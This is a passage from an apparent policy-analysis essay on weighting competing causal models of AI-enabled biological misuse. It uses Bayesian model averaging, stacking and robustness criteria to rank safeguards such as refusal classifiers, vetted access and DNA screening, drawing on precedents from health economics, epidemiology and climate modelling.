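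The probabilities u and v can add up to more than 1, so a funder can be fairly sure of both pathways. With u at 0.9 and v at 0.6, A prevents 60 units on average, B prevents 51 and C prevents 64.5. The ranking depends only on u / (u + v), which is 0.6 here, and the thresholds of 0.46 and 0.67 apply to this ratio. The funder can keep the same thresholds but has to estimate how probable each pathway is rather than decide which model is true.

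The set of models may also omit the true model. When Draper reworked the 1980 oil forecasts to include the omitted scenarios and forecasting error, the 90 per cent range for 1986 widened to about $20–$92. The wider range would have encouraged much more caution, but the actual price of $13 was below it, and slightly below even the 1st percentile of the averaged forecast. For the funder, an omitted model matters most if it would favour a different safeguard, such as better security against states that steal AI models.

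If the funder has no reasonable basis for choosing p, the analyst cannot report an average but can still report the thresholds. For example, the analyst can tell the funder to buy A if the novice-uplift model seems more than twice as likely as its rival, and the funder may be able to judge that without assigning p a number. Thresholds stop helping when the funder's uncertainty about p is very wide. If p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, each of the three safeguards ranks first somewhere in that range.

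Draper points out that an analyst can average a quantity across models only if it means the same thing in each, a condition that observable future events meet automatically. Deaths per year would qualify, but "uplift" might not, because one model could measure it as a novice's chance of finishing a task and the other as the time an expert saves. A weighted sum of the two would be meaningless, even if an analyst had scored both from 0 to 10.

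Under the last premise, preventing 40 units of harm for certain is exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of preventing 80. Some funders would disagree. At p = 0.8, A prevents six more units than C on average, but its effect has a standard deviation of 20 units across the two models, compared with 2 for C. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Data Driven Decision Making* (Papamichalis, Ray and colleagues, 2021) deals with a similar problem for companies that don't know the causal structure behind their data. It reports the expected value and variance of each option and leaves the trade-off to the decision-maker. A funder who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcome needs a different criterion.

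### How the stakes affect the ranking

Even when both models measure the same kind of harm, the amounts can be very different. If expert attacks were ten times as destructive as the funder's table assumes, every figure in the expert column would be multiplied by ten. The averages would become 100 − 40p for A, 700 − 690p for B and 400 − 355p for C. B would then lead until p reached about 0.90, even though the ranking within each column and people's beliefs about which model is right had not changed.

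| Expert column multiplied by | B leads below | C leads between | A leads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 and 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 and 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.988 | 0.988 and 0.995 | 0.995 |

This happens because the formula multiplies each model's probability by the effects under that model. For A to rank higher, the novice-uplift model originally had to be twice as likely as its rival. When the values in the expert column are ten times as large, it has to be twenty times as likely. A model's influence on the ranking therefore depends on the size of its effects as well as its probability.

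If the tenfold difference is real, the result is reasonable. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and a funder who is 80 per cent sure that novices are the main danger may still do more good by guarding against experts. But estimates of severity are often the least reliable numbers in the analysis. Righetti's 90 per cent interval for expected deaths spans a factor of about 300. An error that large in one column would outweigh any ordinary disagreement about p. Anyone who favours B can also raise its average, and so easily win the argument, by describing a worse catastrophe.

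An analyst can address this by varying the severity openly, as in the table above, and showing the funder which combinations of severity and p lead to each choice. This is better than converting each column to percentages of the total harm under that model, which would stop the stakes from affecting the ranking only by assuming that both models involve the same total harm.

Analysts can make a similar mistake when they compare cost per unit of harm prevented by averaging each model's ratio. They should average the harm prevented first, then divide the cost by that average. Suppose each safeguard costs $6 million and p is 0.8. A costs $100,000 per unit under the novice-uplift model and $600,000 under the expert-acceleration model. Averaging these ratios gives $200,000 for A, and the same method gives about $137,000 for C, so C looks cheaper. But A prevents 50 units on average and C prevents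 44, so A costs $120,000 per expected unit and C about $136,000.

### Precedents in health economics

Health economists face the same problem when the treatment they should recommend depends on the structure of their model. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) compares conventional open surgery with a newer repair from inside the blood vessel for patients with a dangerous swelling in the body's main artery. A trial had followed patients for three years on average, and a model projected the costs and benefits over the lifetimes of 74-year-old men.

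The projection depended on three disputed effects on death rates: whether trial patients died of heart and circulatory disease more often than other people, whether the newer operation raised deaths from such disease, and whether it raised deaths from the swelling itself. Including or leaving out each effect gives eight possible models. Jackson and colleagues averaged them with two standard rules for weighting models by their fit to data, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both penalise complicated models, but BIC does so more heavily in large samples. The table shows the chance that the newer operation is worth its cost if the health service will pay £20,000 for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health.

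| Model | Chance of being worth £20,000 per QALY | Extra cost per QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| All three effects included | 1.1% | Costs more and does slightly worse |
| All three effects left out | 52% | £19,800 |
| Average of eight models, AIC weights | 6.9% | £92,800 |
| Average of eight models, BIC weights | 35% | £24,900 |

The choice of model structure changes the decision. If a health service will pay £20,000 per QALY, the simplest model narrowly favours the newer operation, while the fullest model and both averages favour rejecting it. At £40,000 per QALY, the BIC average favours the newer operation but the AIC average still does not.

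Averaging therefore settled the dispute at one price, but at the other the decision still depended on how the models were weighted. AIC and BIC weight them very differently. Multiplying the probabilities that Jackson and colleagues report for the three effects gives the fullest model a weight of 31 per cent under AIC and 0.4 per cent under BIC. The simplest model gets 3 per cent under AIC and 56 per cent under BIC. Both sets of weights come from the same data, including a trial with 1,016 patients. Jackson and colleagues prefer AIC because it is designed to predict well when the underlying process is complex, but a reader who preferred BIC could reach the opposite decision at £40,000.

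Jackson and colleagues left one disputed assumption, the death rate after open surgery, out of their average. In the trial, 5 per cent of patients died within 30 days, while routine hospital records gave 8 per cent. The choice between these figures depends on which patients are more like those the policy will affect, and fit to the trial data can't settle that. Jackson and colleagues say such assumptions can still be averaged, but with weights that come entirely from expert belief. The dispute between the novice-uplift and expert-acceleration models is closer to this case than to the three effects they averaged, because there is no record of AI-assisted biological attacks to test the models against.

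Price, Welton and colleagues, in *Model Averaging in the Presence of Structural Uncertainty about Treatment Effects*, found a similar problem with four asthma treatments compared in three trials. Their models made different assumptions about which changes in a patient's condition the treatments affect. These assumptions could change which treatment came out best, and they also changed how certain the answer seemed. Models that let treatments act only on particular changes had standard errors up to eight or nine times smaller than one that allowed a separate effect on every change. The expected loss from choosing the wrong treatment was several hundred times smaller. An analyst who used only one of the restricted models could easily conclude that more research was pointless, even though much of the certainty came from the restriction.

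### Averaging or backing the likelier model

A simpler alternative to averaging is to pick the more probable model and choose the safeguard that is best under it. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, compares the two approaches when the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. In one example, people who attend a job training programme are more likely to find work. Either the training helps them, or people with good prospects are more likely to sign up, in which case expanding the programme would achieve nothing.

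Kaptein concludes that averaging is worthwhile when there is real doubt about the causal structure, the structures call for substantially different actions, and the loss is sensitive to the difference between those actions. The space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after a launch in cold weather in 1986, shows why the second condition matters. Draper averaged six models of how temperature affected the seals on its rockets. The 90 per cent interval for the chance of damage to the main ring in a seal joint widened from 50–100 per cent under the best single model to 33–100 per cent, but the central estimate stayed at 88 per cent. Given the data, the one model in which cold made no difference had a weight of only 0.5 per cent. Averaging represented the uncertainty better but did not change the advice not to launch.

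The funder meets all three conditions for some values of p. With the original table, a funder who backs the likelier model buys B when p is below 0.5 and A when it is above. Averaging changes the purchase only when p is between 0.46 and 0.67, when the funder buys C instead and gains at most 7.5 units. The gain is much larger when the stakes are unequal. If the expert column is ten times as large and p is 0.6, a funder who backs the likelier model buys A, which prevents 76 units on average, while B would prevent 286. Averaging still changes the choice until p reaches 0.95, so even a funder who is quite confident in one model may need it.

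Kaptein tested the two approaches in 6,400 simulation runs, and averaging produced lower losses overall. The advantage was greatest in small samples, where the direction of causation was hardest to determine. It was also more than twice as large with one method of estimating the probabilities as with the other. These results are narrow in scope because the simulations had only two variables and Kaptein deliberately gave the data features that the estimation methods could exploit. Results on real data are mixed. Hoeting and colleagues report better predictions from averaging in their tutorial's examples, but Draper, in a published comment on the tutorial titled "Model averaging, maybe", calls the practical advantage in one example small. Among liver patients whom averaging classed as high-risk, 81 per cent died, compared with 75 and 72 per cent for two ways of selecting a single model, with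 standard errors of five or six percentage points.

Kaptein also presents a case as a failure of averaging, but the failure occurs only if the analyst averages the recommended actions. In this case, two equally likely structures imply effects in opposite directions, and an action avoids a large loss only if its effect exceeds a fixed threshold. Averaging the two recommended actions might lead to doing almost nothing, which incurs the loss under both structures, while committing to one structure might avoid it. Kaptein's own definition averages the losses instead, and by that measure doing almost nothing is the worst option. The funder could make the same mistake by splitting the budget between A and B in proportion to p. If neither safeguard works at half its normal size, the split prevents no harm. The formula at the start of this section avoids this mistake because it compares the effects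 of complete options, so the funder would have to list a split budget as a separate option with its own figures.

A more serious limit is that averaging can do worse than backing a single model when the probabilities are badly wrong. Kaptein proves that averaging minimises expected loss, but the proof assumes that the true structure is in the set and that the analyst's starting beliefs match the process that generated that structure. Suppose experts are the main danger and the funder mistakenly estimates p at 0.48. Averaging selects C, which prevents 40 units, while backing the likelier model selects B, which prevents 70. One such case could be bad luck, but a funder whose estimates are consistently too high will keep buying the wrong safeguard, however carefully the analyst calculates the average.

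## Where the model weights come from

The averaging formula needs a value for p, the probability that the novice-uplift model is right. Statisticians normally calculate such probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(Mᵢ | data) = P(data | Mᵢ) × P(Mᵢ) / [P(data | M₁) × P(M₁) + … + P(data | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ)]

Here P(Mᵢ) is the probability of model i before anyone sees the data, and P(data | Mᵢ) is the probability of those data if model i is right. With two models, the data change the odds only through the ratio of P(data | M₁) to P(data | M₂). If the data are twice as probable under the first model as under the second, the odds in favour of the first double.

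Nobody has observed an AI-enabled catastrophe, so the most useful data, a record of who caused such events, does not exist. The absence of catastrophes is only weak evidence about p, because both models predict that they are rare. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year under the novice-uplift model and 0.5 per cent under the expert-acceleration model. The probability of ten years without one is then 90 per cent under the first model and 95 per cent under the second, so observing ten such years lowers p from 0.5 to 0.49.

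Even with plenty of data, a model's posterior probability can depend on how wide a range the analyst allows for its parameters. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1. Allowing a range on the scale of 1,000 instead of 10 leaves the parameter estimate nearly the same. But it divides the model's posterior probability by about 100, because the wider range spreads the model's predictions over many values that did not occur. An analyst who described novice uplift as "anywhere from nothing to a thousandfold" could lower the novice-uplift model's probability in the same way.

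### Updating on a trial with novices

Indirect evidence can still change p. Suppose p starts at 0.5, where C (DNA screening) has the highest average, and a trial then finds that AI does not help novices in the laboratory. This null result has a probability of 0.3 under the novice-uplift model, since a trial can miss a real effect, and 0.6 under the expert-acceleration model, since AI might help novices even if experts are the main danger. The new value is

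p = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.33

B (vetted access) now averages 50 units and C averages 41.7, so the funder should switch to B. If the trial had found that AI helped, p would have risen to 0.64 and C would still have had the higher average.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is weaker evidence than this, because it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose the novice-uplift model implies a doubling and the expert-acceleration model implies no effect on novices. The probability of a null result is then 0.64 under the first model and about 0.95 under the second, so a null result lowers p, the weight on the novice-uplift model, from 0.50 to 0.40.

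The trial also used AI systems from mid-2025, while the funder wants protection against current and future ones. The novice-uplift model could be right even if those older systems were not yet good enough to help novices. If there is a one-in-three chance that they were, the probability of a null result under that model rises to 0.85. In that case, p falls only to 0.47, and C stays ahead.

| Trial | Chance of a null result, novice-uplift model | Chance of a null result, expert-acceleration model | New p | Best safeguard |
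|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trial | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 | B |
| As small as the real one | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.40 | B |
| As small, with older AI systems | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.47 | C |

These updates use only the fact that the result was not significant. Updating on the results themselves would use more of the evidence, but it gives conflicting answers. The core sequence had four completions with AI and five without. That split has a probability of about 0.25 if AI makes no difference and 0.10 if AI doubles the chance of success, so it would lower p from 0.5 to 0.29, before any allowance for the age of the systems. But if two of the five completions without AI had been in the AI group, p would have risen to 0.62. The pooled estimate from all five tasks uses more data and barely changes p, because its ratio of 1.4 is about midway in proportional terms between no effect and a doubling. But the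 decision to pool came after the results, so an analyst could defend either update, and one favours B while the other favours C.

### Counting the cases that developers detect

Developers have some records of real misuse. In the biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, the users were working scientists, which might seem to favour the expert-acceleration model. But a count of detected cases depends on whom the developer notices as well as on who misuses AI:

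detected experts / detected novices = (experts / novices) × (detection rate for experts / detection rate for novices)

The table shows two invented situations that produce the same record.

| Situation | Novices | Novices detected | Experts | Experts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly novices | 900 | 18 (2%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mostly experts | 180 | 18 (10%) | 300 | 30 (10%) |

Experts make up 30 of the 48 detected cases in both situations, but they are a tenth of the misusers in one and well over half in the other. Unless the developer knows the detection rates, the count gives almost no reason to change p.

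A developer's records could be biased toward either experts or novices. Experts may be easier to find because they exchange thousands of technical messages, or because investigators look specifically at state-linked institutions. But novices ask the blunt questions about known weapons that classifiers are designed to catch, so they may be easier to find instead. People who run a downloaded AI model on their own computers do not appear in the records.

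A developer could estimate its detection rates by having testers pose as novices and as experts, then counting how many its monitoring catches. It could also review a random sample of accounts, although misuse is so rare that the sample would need to be very large. Even a count of misusers adjusted for those the monitoring missed would cover only people who sought help from AI, and one of them might pose more danger than all the others combined.

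### Asking experts

Oakley suggests that without data, weighting models means weighting experts. The main survey on AI and biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Its panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, more than three quarters of them with doctorates, and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates under different assumptions about AI and safeguards. The table gives the experts' median answers.

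| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards on AI models were protections against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's refusals) and a requirement to keep leading models proprietary. The screening rule covered both customers and orders. Together, these measures removed about 90% of the added risk.

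This is encouraging for a government that can adopt the whole package, but it doesn't give the funder a value for p. The last two rows apply only if AI has already given half of non-experts a dangerous skill, which is the central claim of the novice-uplift model. The safeguard forecast therefore belongs in the novice column of the funder's table. Even there, the funder can't use a figure for the whole package to rank A against C, and the package doesn't include B.

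The panel also misjudged how soon AI would match the top virologists. Most participants expected this only after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Later forecasts did not rise to the level the panel had predicted if AI reached this point. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that began after August 2025, in which the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The later respondents may not have known about the o3 result, or may have given it less weight than the panel did.

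### Pooled forecasts and unstated models

The Institute's summary gives the panel's numbers without the reasons behind them. Two experts could both answer 1 per cent, one because of novices and the other because of state laboratories. Their matching answers would hide a disagreement that matters to the funder, since the first would buy A and the second B.

Pooling forecasts combines causal models of misuse that nobody has stated. With a mean, each model's weight is the share of the panel that holds it, so whoever recruits the panel also sets the weights. A median can be worse because it can give a minority's model no weight. Suppose five forecasters estimate how much harm each safeguard would prevent, and three assume misuse by novices while two assume misuse by experts. If forecasters who share an assumption give the same estimate, the median is the estimate for novices, whatever the other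 two forecast.

| Safeguard | Each of three forecasters | Each of two forecasters | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: classifiers and refusals on general models | 60 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| B: vetted access and monitoring for specialists | 10 | 70 | 34 | 10 |
| C: screening of DNA orders and customers | 45 | 40 | 43 | 45 |

The mean favours C, as Bayesian model averaging does at p = 0.6. The median exactly reproduces the majority's column and favours A, as if p were 1. When a panel is split between two causal models, the median can discard one of them entirely. Medians are still a sensible protection against a few wild guesses, and the Institute reports them for that kind of quantity.

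Righetti handled this better when reviewing the estimate for lone attackers. The 11 reviewers gave a range for each factor and each group of actors, saw the total that their answers implied, and could then give a different total if they distrusted the model, as several did. Righetti also published some of their reasons, and one of these would change which group matters most. On Righetti's central values, AI adds about seven times as much risk through less trained people as through biologists with PhDs, assuming that every group's epidemics are equally deadly. One reviewer expected that PhD biologists could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates. If the ratio were 100 for both science graduates and the least trained group, AI would add about 14 times as much harm through PhD biologists as through everyone else. This difference would not have been visible if the reviewers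 had estimated only the total risk.

Reviewers also disagreed about motive. Four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two thought the opposite. Publishing reasons like these is fairly safe, but a detailed explanation of how an attack would succeed could help an attacker. Organisers could avoid much of that danger by asking for numbers broken down by type of actor, but not for methods.

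Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial and then to reconsider the risk. Their median prediction was that 12 per cent of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8 and 16 per cent. A funder might therefore give superforecasters more weight, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The most accurate respondents had a median risk estimate of 0.18 per cent, which is low but well within the range of the others.

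Of the 65 people who answered again after the trial, 26 lowered their risk forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial was not the only influence. The lower median doesn't show how they changed p, because someone could lower their forecast either by giving the novice-uplift model less weight or by keeping its weight and expecting less uplift within it. Those who left their forecast unchanged may have been worried about experts all along, or may have thought the trial was too small or too old to matter.

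Conditional forecasts can give a rough idea of the causal model behind them. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median risk forecast rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If all the risk depended on novices' success in the laboratory, a fivefold rise in success would have raised the forecast to about 1.5 per cent. A rise to 0.7 per cent is consistent with about a third of the risk depending on novices' success. But the remaining two thirds would not all belong to the expert-acceleration model, because the question also counted laboratory accidents.

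### A model that nobody listed

Both of the funder's models assume that attackers use AI services hosted by developers. In a third model, attackers use open-weight or stolen AI models instead. Steph Guerra of RAND notes that developers cannot enforce safety controls on open-weight models after releasing them. Safeguards A and B would then do very little, but C would still work because attackers would need materials whichever AI they used. Suppose that under this third model A and B each prevent 5 units of harm and C prevents 35.

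| Safeguard | Novice-uplift (0.35) | Expert-acceleration (0.45) | Bypass (0.20) | Average of three models | Average without the bypass model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 5 | 26.5 | 31.9 |
| B | 10 | 70 | 5 | 36 | 43.75 |
| C | 45 | 40 | 35 | 40.75 | 42.2 |

C leads when all three models are included. If the analyst drops the bypass model and rescales the other two weights to add up to 1, they become 0.4375 and 0.5625, and B leads. C leads once the bypass model's weight reaches about 5 per cent. Leaving the model out gives it a weight of zero, which few people would defend.

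The funder can't list every possible model, but can work out how strongly an unlisted one would have to favour A to change the decision. At p = 0.6 in the original table, C's average is 3 units higher than A's. Suppose the funder reserves 10 per cent of the probability for "something else" and scales down the other weights. The listed models then contribute 2.7 units to C's lead, so A would overtake C only if it prevented over 27 units more than C under the unknown model. The funder can then ask specialists whether any plausible pathway would favour classifiers that strongly.

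The problem is harder when the analyst knows that every model in the set is wrong. Statisticians call a set "closed" if it contains the true model, and "open" if it does not and nobody can write the true model down. Oakley explains that giving a model in an open set a probability of being true is not meaningful. The funder's models are simplifications, so p has a literal meaning only if the funder restates them as claims that could be true, such as "AI adds more harm through novices than through experts".

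More data would not fix the average in an open set. Yao and colleagues generated data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and used eight candidate curves to model them, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. With enough data, Bayesian model averaging gives nearly all the weight to the curve centred on 3, because it is the closest. A mixture of the curves centred on 3 and 4 would predict better. Similarly, if real attacks involved both novices and experts, a long record could lead the funder to put almost all the weight on one column, even though neither column described the attacks well.

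The weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the models. In the same example, adding a second copy of the curve centred on 4 doubles the prior weight on that curve. An analyst who gave equal weight to three versions of the novice-uplift model and one of the expert-acceleration model would in effect set p at 0.75 and rank A first. Analysts can correct for this by giving each of the similar models less weight, but only if they notice the similarity.

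### Choosing weights by their predictions

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for open sets. This method does not ask how likely each model is to be true. It looks for the mixture of models that would have predicted past outcomes best. For each outcome, the analyst fits every model to the rest of the data and records the probability that it gives to the outcome left out. The analyst then chooses the weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that maximise

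(1/n) × the sum over all n outcomes of log[w₁ × p₁(yᵢ) + … + wₖ × pₖ(yᵢ)]

where pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability that model k gives to outcome i without having seen it. In the example with the eight curves, stacking combines several of them, and adding copies of one curve does not affect its predictions. In a simulated regression problem where every candidate model was wrong, stacking predicted new data better than Bayesian model averaging or choosing a single model.

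Stacking fits model weights to observed outcomes, but there are none for AI-enabled biological catastrophes, so every set of weights fits equally well. A handful of attacks would not be enough either, because the method can be unstable in small samples. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. By that standard, a model with six parameters would need at least 30 observed attacks.

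An analyst could instead stack models on intermediate outcomes, such as the results of trials with novices and experts. But the weights that best predict who completes a laboratory task may not best predict who would attack, or how much harm a safeguard would prevent. Cyber misuse is a more promising case because attacks are frequent and some victims report their losses. Analysts could score competing models of ransomware against those losses each year, if they accounted for unreported attacks. To rank safeguards, they would also need to compare losses with and without each safeguard, since two models can predict the same losses but different effects from a safeguard.

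## Robustness across models

A funder who can't defend any value of p can still look for something that holds under both causal models. Analysts call this robustness, in two senses. A finding is robust if the models agree on it, and a choice is robust if it does acceptably well under every model, even if the models agree on little else. Both of the funder's models rank C (DNA screening) second, which is a robust finding, but that alone doesn't make C worth funding. RAND uses the second sense when it calls its biosecurity strategy robust across a range of possible futures.

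### Agreement among outbreak models

Research on epidemics offers some of the best evidence on whether models that disagree about the size of a problem can still agree about the remedy. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) reran 37 published models of Ebola in the same simulated setting, a population of 10,000 with ten infectious people. They compared five measures, assuming each would change its target by 30 per cent. Without any measures, the models projected between 184 and 9,887 cases. Yet safer funerals ranked first in 22 of the 37 models and in the top two in 29. Reducing transmission in the community ranked first in ten models and in the top two in 33.

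The rankings therefore agreed much more than the projections did. One likely reason is that some errors affect every option equally. A misuse model that overestimates the number of attackers tenfold also overestimates every safeguard's effect tenfold, so the order stays the same. Errors in a model's structure do not cancel in this way. Li and colleagues found that rankings differed more between model structures than within them. They estimated that health authorities who knew the right model before acting could reduce cases by a further 11 per cent. Knowing only the right structure would achieve 82 per cent of that gain, while knowing only the approximate number of cases would achieve 12 per cent.

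Much of the agreement about funerals also came from the method. Of the 37 models, 22 had no separate stage for funerals, and 21 of those ranked safer funerals first. Only one of the 15 models with a funeral stage did the same. To test safer funerals in a model without that stage, Li and colleagues took the average share of transmission that funerals caused in the eight most detailed models and reduced total transmission to match. The 17 simplest models all used the same averages, so their rankings could not differ much. Six of the eight detailed models ranked community measures first instead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such choices may prevent a fair comparison.

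The ranking also depended on the assumption of equal effects. Community measures came first in 32 of the 37 models if they cut transmission by 50 per cent while the others stayed at 30 per cent. A funder who assumed that every safeguard was equally effective against its own target could get a similarly fragile ranking.

In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) studied COVID-19 during the pandemic. Sixteen groups used 17 models to project six months in a typical US county of 100,000 people under four policies for non-essential workplaces: staying closed, reopening when cases fell to 5 per cent of their peak, reopening two weeks after the peak, and reopening at once. The groups submitted projections, discussed the anonymous results, and then submitted revised projections.

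| Policy | Median infections, all models combined | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 8,527 | 184 |
| Reopen at 5% of peak | 66% fewer than reopening at once | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after peak | 46% fewer than reopening at once | 96 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |

The models again agreed more on how the options ranked than on the numbers. All of them ranked immediate reopening worst for infections, but their estimates of how many infections it would cause varied widely. The combined results ranked the options in the same order for infections, deaths, peak hospital use and the chance of a new outbreak, and in the reverse order for days of closure. A county therefore couldn't choose an option from the models' agreement alone. It also had to decide how much closure it would accept to prevent infections.

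A ranking can be robust even when all the options are poor. Even the best policy for health left a 71 per cent chance of a new outbreak. A ranking also doesn't show how much the options differ. Staying closed and reopening after two weeks had similar median peaks in hospital use, but the chance of exceeding the county's 200 beds was 11 per cent for staying closed and 34 per cent for reopening.

Shea and colleagues leave open whether rankings generally need fewer models than projections do. Their result may not carry over to misuse, for two reasons. First, the four policies they compared were stronger and weaker versions of one measure, so almost any model in which people infect each other at work would rank them in the same order. The funder's safeguards act on different people, and the two causal models rank them in opposite orders. Second, epidemic modellers can compare their projections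 with real outbreaks. In 84 similar counties that stayed closed, the median number of reported deaths was 48, compared with a projected 73. Modellers of AI-enabled catastrophes have no such record to check their projections against.

Misuse modellers could still hold a discussion between rounds, as these groups did. In the first round, the groups disagreed about the number of days closed even under permanent closure, because they had started counting on different dates. The disagreement disappeared once they agreed on a definition. The terms "vetted access" and "novice" are at least as ambiguous.

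### Shared assumptions

Agreement among models is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose each of five models has a 70 per cent chance of identifying the better of two safeguards. If their errors are independent and all five favour the same safeguard, there is about a 99 per cent chance that it is the better one. If all five depend on one shared assumption, the chance stays at 70 per cent, because the other four models add no evidence. Even a 50 per cent chance that they share such an assumption lowers the probability from 99 to about 74 per cent.

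Climate scientists have a similar dispute. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, by the philosophers Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg, describes an argument by Stainforth and colleagues that global climate models depend on one another so heavily that their agreement should not increase anyone's confidence. On this view, the models show a range of outcomes that planners can't rule out, and the true range may be wider.

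Adding models helps if their errors are random, but much less if the errors are all in the same direction. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* tested this with two outbreaks. Adding noisy models had little effect on which control measure was chosen, but adding biased ones affected how robust the ranking was.

All nine cyber models by Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI system. Only because of this assumption, all nine would show that refusals and vetted access prevent no harm, which could mislead a funder who relied on them. Before counting how many models support a safeguard, an analyst should check which assumption would reverse the result if changed, and how many of the models share it.

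### Three criteria for a robust choice

The funder can look for a robust choice even when the models' rankings conflict. Three criteria are common.

The first is the best worst case, which means choosing the safeguard that prevents the most harm under its least favourable model. A and B each prevent 10 units under their less favourable model, while C prevents at least 40.

The second is the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the harm reduction the funder loses under a given model by not buying the best safeguard for that model. The most that any safeguard prevents is 60 units of harm under the novice-uplift model and 70 under the expert-acceleration model.

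| Safeguard | Regret, novice-uplift model | Regret, expert-acceleration model | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: classifiers and refusals | 60 − 60 = 0 | 70 − 10 = 60 | 60 |
| B: vetted access | 60 − 10 = 50 | 70 − 70 = 0 | 50 |
| C: DNA screening | 60 − 45 = 15 | 70 − 40 = 30 | 30 |

C again ranks first. *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* proposes this criterion for climate policy because it does not require weighting the competing climate models.

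The third criterion is a set minimum that a safeguard must reach under every model. If the funder requires 30 units, only C qualifies. All three safeguards qualify if the minimum is 10 or less, and none do if it is above 40, so the funder may need another rule to decide.

All three criteria favour C in the original table, but they can disagree when AI adds more harm under one model than another. Suppose AI adds 100 units of harm under each model, and we then multiply the expert column and its total by ten. The safeguard that does best in the worst case now depends on whether "worst case" means the least harm prevented or the most harm left over.

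| Criterion | Original table | Expert harm ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum harm prevented | C (40) | A (60) |
| Lowest maximum harm left | C (60) | B (300) |
| Smallest maximum regret | C (30) | B (50) |

If the danger from experts increases hugely, the first criterion leads the funder to buy the safeguard that does least against them. Every safeguard then prevents less harm under the novice-uplift model than under any other, so the comparison depends only on that column. A funder who wants to avoid the worst outcome should therefore look at the harm each safeguard leaves. Regret avoids the problem because it compares safeguards within each model, where the total harm is the same for all of them.

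### Robustness and averaging

The robust criteria ignore how probable each model is, so they can conflict with Bayesian model averaging. At p = 0.3, A prevents 25 units on average, B prevents 52 and C prevents 41.5. Averaging therefore favours B, while the regret criterion still favours C, which prevents 10.5 fewer units on average. At p = 0.05, the funder is nearly certain that experts are the main danger, but the regret criterion still favours C, which now prevents almost 27 fewer units than B on average.

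Economists have compared the two approaches for monetary policy. In *Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments* (2003), Brock, Durlauf and West argue that policymakers can choose a policy without identifying the true model of the economy, as long as they know their own preferences and the probabilities of the outcomes under each policy. Averaging across models provides those probabilities. The main alternative in the paper starts from one core model and protects against unfavourable departures from it. Their 2004 paper, *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation*, traces this alternative to Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which judges each policy by its loss under the least favourable model. It notes that policymakers could also apply the rule to models that differ greatly from one another, as the funder's do.

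Brock and colleagues prefer averaging but give two reasons why a policymaker might want more than an average. The policymaker may want policies whose effects don't depend much on which model is right, and may want to avoid changing policy every time new evidence shifts the model weights. The second reason could matter to the funder, because a vetting programme takes time to build and a small trial could move p back and forth across a threshold weight.

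Their results show why consistent performance across models is not enough. They tested the Taylor rule, a simple formula for setting interest rates from inflation and output, and found that its performance varied relatively little across models. For each of two classes of models, they then tuned a second rule to the most probable model. In one class, the tuned rule did better than the Taylor rule under every model. In the other, it generally did better but made the economy unstable under a few improbable models.

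In the first class, the worst-case, regret and averaging criteria would all favour the tuned rule over the Taylor rule, even if the tuned rule's results varied more. In the second class, the worst-case criterion would reject the tuned rule because of the unstable models. The regret criterion would probably reject it too, since the loss from instability would be far larger than the gain elsewhere. Averaging would multiply that loss by the small probability of those models, so the ranking would depend on how bad the instability was.

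Brock and colleagues also mention an approach by Charles Manski that keeps any policy that is best under at least one model consistent with the data. It would keep A and B but discard C, which is best under neither model. This approach can therefore discard the most robust option.

### Robust decision making

The three criteria work with a finished table. Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses the models to find out where a plan would fail and then to improve it. It has four main steps:

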